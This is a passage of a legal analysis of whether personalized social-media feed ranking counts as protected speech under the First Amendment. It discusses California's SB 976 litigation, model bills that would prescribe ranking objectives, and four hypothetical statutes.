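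In his 2024 ruling on NetChoice's suit, Judge Davila reasoned that when a feed shows a cat video without comment, a user who takes this to mean "we think you like cats" is drawing their own inference. One can defend him by saying that a tabloid editor reads the stories, while the companies' models select posts based on the reader, but a newspaper surely has a right to print a weekly bestseller list, which reflects only what customers bought. Readers of the list are at least told what it measures, while the feed comes with no explanation. The lack of one seems a thin basis for denying feeds all protection, though it might justify giving them less protection than a front page.

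Automation alone probably doesn't decide whether a ranked feed is protected speech. Stuart Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, argued in *Algorithms and Speech* (2013) that editing by algorithm is still speech as long as people make the substantive editorial choices and the computer carries them out. A rule that demotes posts about extreme dieting clearly passes that test. A rule to show each user whatever will keep them watching is a harder case, because people set the goal without specifying which posts to show. EPIC would say that the machine then makes every choice that matters, while Calvert would say that the programmers made an editorial choice when they decided to show people what interests them.

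A company that persuades courts that its ranking is speech may lose its Section 230 immunity for what it recommends. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, and held that Section 230 therefore did not protect it from claims over a ten-year-old's death.

### Young users' rights

Masnick worries most that, if recommendations are not speech, the government could dictate what platforms recommend, and eventually how Google orders search results. SB 976 exempts searches, but Davila's reasoning might still apply to them. The danger is real, but platforms' rights are not the only safeguard against it. A law that made Google bury criticism of the governor would violate the critics' rights even if Google had none.

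Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, notes that the litigation over SB 976 has mostly concerned the companies. In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, filed a brief together with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation, arguing that the law also violates the rights of teenage users.

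EFF had set out the reasoning during the previous appeal, in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Freedom to Read Foundation* (2025). The posts in a ranked feed are speech, whether or not the ranking itself is. Teenagers use social media to publish art, argue about politics and find people like themselves. An online church that one teenager started on the gaming platform Roblox came to serve some 40,000 young people in more than 85 countries. Users also write and tag their posts so that recommendation systems will pick them up. When California cuts minors off from those systems, it becomes harder for speakers to find an audience and for teenagers to find speech they would value.

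The group compares a feed to a librarian who suggests books based on what a reader has borrowed, or even on the reader's tattoos. If California barred librarians from doing this for minors without a parent's consent, young readers would lose the librarian's advice and also have more trouble finding the books. Being able to search the catalogue would not help much, because they would not know to search for books they had never heard of.

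Because this argument rests on the trouble finding books, it doesn't require the recommendation to be speech and could succeed where the platforms' argument fails. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not speech. That tax singled out the press, and SB 976 is broader, but the case shows that a state can burden speech by regulating the means of distributing it.

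Davila rejected the companies' claim about users' rights, partly because he found that the feeds themselves are not expressive. That reasoning, which Masnick calls circular, does not answer the claim, since the videos in the feeds are expressive. Davila's better answer was that minors can still search for anything they want. Nelson had similarly written that all the content other users create remains available to them.

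EFF replies that *United States v. Playboy*, the cable case on which Keller relies, also involved speech that willing viewers could still get. Davila distinguishes the case on its facts. Most cable operators complied with that law by showing the channels only at night, so nobody in their areas could watch them for two-thirds of the day, whereas a teenager can look up a video at any hour. The burden in *Playboy* was therefore heavier, but EFF is surely right that search is a poor substitute for discovery on a site with billions of posts. SB 976 seems to impose a moderate burden on users rather than none.

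If a court agreed, California would have to justify the law, but it might still win. EFF wants strict scrutiny, but the Ninth Circuit has already held that the Act as a whole is content-neutral. The plaintiffs may also face a procedural obstacle because they are companies. Nelson refused to let NetChoice rely on internet users' interests in its as-applied challenge to the age checks, and said that users who object must bring their own. Davila nevertheless considered the users' claim on its merits.

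The argument would also work differently against a law that replaced one ranking objective with another. Under a wellbeing mandate, teenagers would still get personalized recommendations, but the grant guide would gain the audience that the celebrity clip lost. The clip's owner could complain of lost reach, but a teenager would find it harder to show that speech in general had become less accessible.

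### The appeal

Davila said that further evidence could still show the feed rules to be unconstitutional. Later in August he also refused to suspend them during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). On September 10 the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports. California's October brief argues that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, according to MediaPost. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by early December. It could uphold Davila's decision without accepting that a feed is a mirror, by assuming that the feeds are speech and finding that the law passes intermediate scrutiny.

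## Whether requiring a ranking objective regulates design or content

Supporters of design-based regulation believe that a legislature can change what a feed maximizes without deciding which posts people may see. Their opponents reply that the objective determines what people see, so a legislature can't regulate one without the other. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 rulings on SB 976 offer some support to both sides.

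### The case for regulating design

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, a set of draft provisions for legislators, makes the main argument that such a requirement regulates design. The institute calls setting a ranking objective "distinct and separate from any content moderation", because engineers do it before the system delivers any posts. A rule about the objective applies equally to a sermon and a football clip, so companies would not have to judge individual posts in the way that worries Keller.

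Some lawmakers have responded to engagement ranking by trying to ban personalization or promote chronological feeds. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call this a "false choice" in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*. They want platforms to let users switch between ranking systems, at least one of which must serve users' long-term interests. Minors would get such a system by default. Platforms would also publish the data and weights behind their rankings and run "holdout" experiments, in which some users keep the old design for a year or more while everyone else gets the new one. Platforms now reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and a year-long comparison could reveal harm that a two-week test misses.

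In *Beyond the Editorial Analogy*, law professors Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein offer a legal framework that suits these proposals. According to The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025), they want courts to ask how much a particular rule burdens expression and how well the government can justify it, rather than whether a platform is an editor, because moderation ranges from banning users to slightly demoting a post. Courts would also weigh the interests of platforms, the people who post and the wider public. Langvardt and Rozenshtein think content-neutral design requirements could survive this test, but warn that a poorly designed rule can make a platform worse for its users.

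The point about timing proves less than the institute suggests, because an editor who decides on Monday to lead every edition with crime has also decided before seeing the stories. The three-post example showed that changing the objective can reverse the order of a feed even when every post stays available. The better argument for design rules is that the legislature doesn't care which posts rise or fall, but whether that argument holds depends on how the statute is written.

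### Bills that prescribe an objective

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (November 2025) would require a feed that uses personal data to maximize, by default, at least one measure of "long-term user value". The bill defines this as outcomes that match a user's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", as expressed in settings, surveys or ratings. Clicks, watch time and even likes would not count. The company would choose its own measures, and users could pick a different feed. The attorney general could enforce the law, and users could sue for at least $5,000 per violation.

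The "worth my time" score would probably qualify as a measure, so a company could comply by putting the grant guide on top. It is less clear whether the company could still apply its own standards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute treats ranking as separate from moderation, but its model bill has no clause protecting a platform's demotion rules, and the bill's definition of a recommender system covers any automated method of selecting or ordering posts. If teenagers rate extreme-dieting videos highly and the platform demotes them anyway, a user could argue that the feed no longer maximizes the required score. Under the bill's terms, courts should not read it in a way that conflicts with the First Amendment, but an explicit exemption for demotion rules would be safer. In *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, the institute concedes that there is "no guarantee" a law based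 on the model would survive.

The Minnesota Legislature's similar *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), or HF 4400, would have required ranking systems to optimize for posts that matched the user's expressed preferences and that "a varied set of account holders" considered high quality. Ranking systems could not have promoted unrelated posts to maximize engagement. Companies could not have inferred preferences from time spent, comments or shares, since people also react to posts they think are bad. The bill covered platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active users, and only the attorney general could have enforced it.

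The quality requirement obliged platforms to do more than give users what they ask for. "Varied" meant people with different behaviours and histories, so a post that only one political camp admired could lose reach even among users who wanted more like it. The bill named no topic or viewpoint, but it favoured speech with broad appeal, and a platform for committed activists might reasonably object to that preference.

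The bill drew mostly on recommendations in a report by the state's attorney general, according to *Bill Summary H.F. 4400* (Hopkins, 2024). A House committee approved it over industry opposition, the Minnesota House reported. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, compared it to the Florida and Texas laws at issue in *Moody*. The comparison is only partly fair, because those laws limited platforms' ability to remove or demote posts, while the Minnesota bill would have prescribed what to promote. But all three would have replaced some of the platforms' judgment with the state's.

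HF 4400 did not advance past a second reading in March 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists it as dead. A Senate committee set the companion bill aside in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024). Some of the bill's language seems to have become law anyway, because a later Minnesota bill amends an existing statute that uses the term "accessible user interface". The ranking duty probably did not become law, since legislators introduced new bills on the subject in 2026. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* identifies these as SF 4380 and HF 3980, which would both require default feeds to maximize long-term value. An Illinois senator introduced the full model bill the same year, and an Alabama bill borrowed parts of it.

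### Objections to the design label

Critics doubt that "design" describes these laws accurately. Withrow and Weissmann argue that rules on how algorithms sort content "inherently affect platform owners' freedom of speech and association" in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Their example is the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2021 Senate bill that would have required services to offer a feed without user-specific data. They say a hiking app that could not recommend nearby trails would be useless. However, the bill exempted data that users explicitly provided for that purpose, so a hiker could have entered a location.

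Their constitutional claim is too broad for the Ninth Circuit, which has said that some personalized algorithms are probably not expressive. Their doubts about the benefits of regulation are more persuasive. They cite a study in which people who switched to chronological feeds became more likely to click on partisan news, so a state that bans one objective can't assume that its replacement will be healthier.

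In *I Built This Algo Brick By Brick*, written for the research group the Future of Free Speech, Kazaryan (2025) argues that making platforms structure their feeds in "government-approved ways" would violate settled doctrine. She calls the exception Justice Barrett raised in *Moody*, for algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, "narrow and mostly theoretical", because people set the priorities for every real system. Judge Davila has since applied reasoning similar to Barrett's to three of the largest services, so the exception is no longer theoretical, although the appeal may narrow it again. Kazaryan objects to the government requiring a ranking method, but not to ranking by stated preferences. She praises Pinterest for using surveys to personalize its feeds, and wants users to be able to choose among competing recommendation services.

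Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, predicts in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023) that reformers will try to "de-constitutionalize" internet regulation by turning disputes about speech into technical and statutory questions on which courts defer to legislatures. He compares this to the New Deal, after which courts stopped treating most economic regulation as a constitutional matter. Reformers might, for example, classify platforms as common carriers, like railways, or give them public duties like those of broadcasters. Balkin does not list product design among these theories, but it could work the same way. If a ranking objective is only a product feature, the state needs only a rational basis to regulate it.

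Balkin does not think this strategy is necessarily hostile to free speech. American courts rarely balance a platform's speech rights against its users', and they usually protect the platform when the two conflict. But he observes that both the left and the right have reasons to use the strategy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the state's moderation law by classifying moderation as censorship instead of speech. If courts accept that ranking is mere design, they must accept that argument from every legislature, including one that thinks political argument is bad for teenagers.

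### How the Ninth Circuit drew the line

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit panel classified several parts of SB 976 without relying on the word "design". NetChoice argued that the whole Act was content-based, partly because its focus on social media singled out social interaction. Judge Nelson rejected this argument because the Act covers any site that personalizes user-generated posts, whatever people use the site for.

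On the exemption for shopping and review sites, he relied on *City of Austin v. Reagan* (2022), in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a law is content-based whenever someone must read the speech to apply it. This helps the drafters of ranking laws, because a law would not trigger strict scrutiny merely because an auditor might have to look at posts to find out what a feed maximizes.

Nelson held that the rule against showing minors like counts, by contrast, was content-based, even though in ordinary language a rule that removes a feature from the screen is a design rule. The restriction depended on what the platform's description of a post would communicate. A platform could show a minor the post, and could presumably mention that other people had reacted to it, but could not say how many. The rule failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged websites to offer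 voluntary filters for like counts, or educated children and parents about them. The panel did not ask whether those measures would work as well. If other courts accept such alternatives as readily, almost any content-based rule about feeds will fail, because a state can always encourage voluntary filters.

NetChoice objected that the private-account default, which shuts out strangers, treats some speakers differently from others. Nelson answered that such a distinction is suspect only when it reflects a content preference, and here a stranger and a friend might want to share the same message. Under intermediate scrutiny, he reasoned that minors who cannot reach a worldwide audience cannot shape their habits to win its approval, which should reduce screen time. The panel accepted this link as a matter of logic and did not discuss any study. It thought the default fitted the state's purpose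 closely enough, even though the default did not stop minors from talking to strangers on other services and applied no matter why a minor used the site.

Companies could try to extend the like-count ruling to engagement ranking by arguing that the top position in a feed conveys the message "people like you watched this", and that a ban on engagement ranking suppresses that message. The panel did not decide this, because NetChoice's challenge to the feed rules failed on other grounds. The analogy seems weak because a like count is a fact anyone can read, while users cannot tell from the order of a feed why a post came first.

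### Four possible statutes

The table applies these rulings to four hypothetical laws. No court has considered any of them, so the entries are inferences.

| Statute | Does it turn on the message? | Whose standard does it impose? | What must the state show? | Less restrictive option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization based on behaviour without the user's consent | No | None, beyond the user's choice about data | That users lack control over their data | A right to opt out |
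| Ranking must follow the user's stated preferences | No, if users can ask for anything | Mostly the user's | That behaviour is a poor guide to what people want | A feed that users can choose |
| Ranking must maximize measured wellbeing | Perhaps, depending on the measure | The state's, if it chooses the measure | That ranking causes harm and the new objective reduces it | Time limits, or an optional wellbeing feed |
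| Platforms must demote named harmful topics | Yes | The state's | Serious harm caused by those posts | Filters that users control |

The consent rule is the easiest to defend. It resembles SB 976, except that users give consent themselves rather than through a parent. The state could defend it on privacy grounds without proving that feeds make anyone unhappy. *Sorrell*, the case about doctors' prescribing records, would be the companies' best precedent, because Vermont's law also required consent. But that law specifically restricted the use of data for marketing, while this rule would apply to every subject and every company that personalizes a feed. An opt-out would burden platforms less, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive rule.

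A stated-preference rule specifies what the company must do with the data, so it takes away more discretion. As with the model bill, platforms would need to remain free to apply their own content standards. The rule would also have to respect preferences its drafters might dislike. If an adult asks for whatever will hold their attention, a law that refuses the request enforces the state's idea of a good preference. Evidence that what people say they want differs from what they click on supports this rule, but it may justify only giving people an option, which is all that *Better Feeds* seeks for adults in its core recommendations.

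The wellbeing rule names no topic, yet it could change which topics people see. If the measure is daily mood, a platform might have to demote news of a famine because it makes people sad. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a parade fee that could rise with the expected cost of policing a hostile crowd, and held that listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation. A challenger would argue that a law penalizing posts for upsetting readers is likewise not content-neutral. California could avoid much of this objection by measuring lost sleep or hours of use, but a time limit would address those harms more directly.

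The wellbeing rule also needs the most evidence. A survey showing that heavy users are unhappier would not establish that the ranking objective caused their unhappiness, since unhappy people may use social media more. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Court applied strict scrutiny and rejected studies that showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression. Intermediate scrutiny gives a legislature more room to make predictions, but the legislature would still have to explain why the new objective should help. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Platform Design in Policy and Industry* acknowledges that policymakers need stronger scientific consensus about which design changes reduce which harms. Holdout experiments could supply some of the missing evidence before a state makes any objective compulsory.

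A rule demoting posts about extreme dieting would almost certainly face strict scrutiny because it depends on what the posts are about. A user-controlled filter is the obvious alternative, and the Ninth Circuit accepted a voluntary filter as sufficient for like counts. Researchers may find it easier to link particular posts to eating disorders than to measure the effect of a whole ranking system, so the state's evidence might be strongest for a rule like this, even though courts are most likely to strike it down.

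### When the state supplies the values

Suppose the wellbeing rule applies to a large video app that ranks by predicted watch time and a small religious network that ranks posts by how well they fit its teachings. If, as Davila argues, engagement ranking merely reflects users' interests back to them, the video app expresses nothing by ranking, and a court could find that the rule doesn't restrict its speech. The religious network's ranking does express its values, and the rule would replace them with the state's. As The Regulatory Review explains, Langvardt and Rozenshtein also think that a niche platform with a viewpoint may have a stronger First Amendment claim than a large one that presents itself as a public square. The rule would then be harder to enforce against companies that had already rejected maximizing engagement than against those that still do it.

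Even if the video app's current ranking expresses nothing, the company can still object to having to adopt one that does. If ranking for wellbeing conveys a view about what is good for people, the rule makes the company convey the state's view. Kazaryan cites a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court would not let California make a utility include third parties' messages in its billing envelopes. The state could reply that everyone would know the law required the ranking, but Kagan wrote in *Moody* that the Court has never made a compiler's protection depend on whether people might misattribute the speech.

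California would do better to argue that a wellbeing score can be as mechanical as a click score. The company asks users how they feel, a model predicts their answers, and the feed ranks posts by those predictions. The argument works if users decide what counts as wellbeing, but then the law is close to a stated-preference rule. If the state writes the questions, it also decides what counts as a good answer. A state that required platforms to ask whether a post made users prouder of their country would clearly be promoting a message, and asking whether a post left them calmer differs only in degree.

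Companies might also change their rankings to strengthen their First Amendment claims. A video app could publish a statement of its values and make a few matching adjustments. Davila's approach would make this less effective, because he examines moderation and scoring separately. A company that built a substantial civility score into its ranking would have a stronger claim. Supporters of reform might not object, since the feed would no longer maximize engagement alone.

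A legislature could avoid some of these problems by restricting behavioural data without prescribing a replacement, or by exempting platforms that rank according to their own published standards. NetChoice would probably challenge an exemption because it would treat some companies better than others. Under the reasoning that saved the private-account default, this unequal treatment would matter only if the exemption reflected a preference about content. An exemption equally open to a church, a trade union and a fan club would probably survive the challenge.
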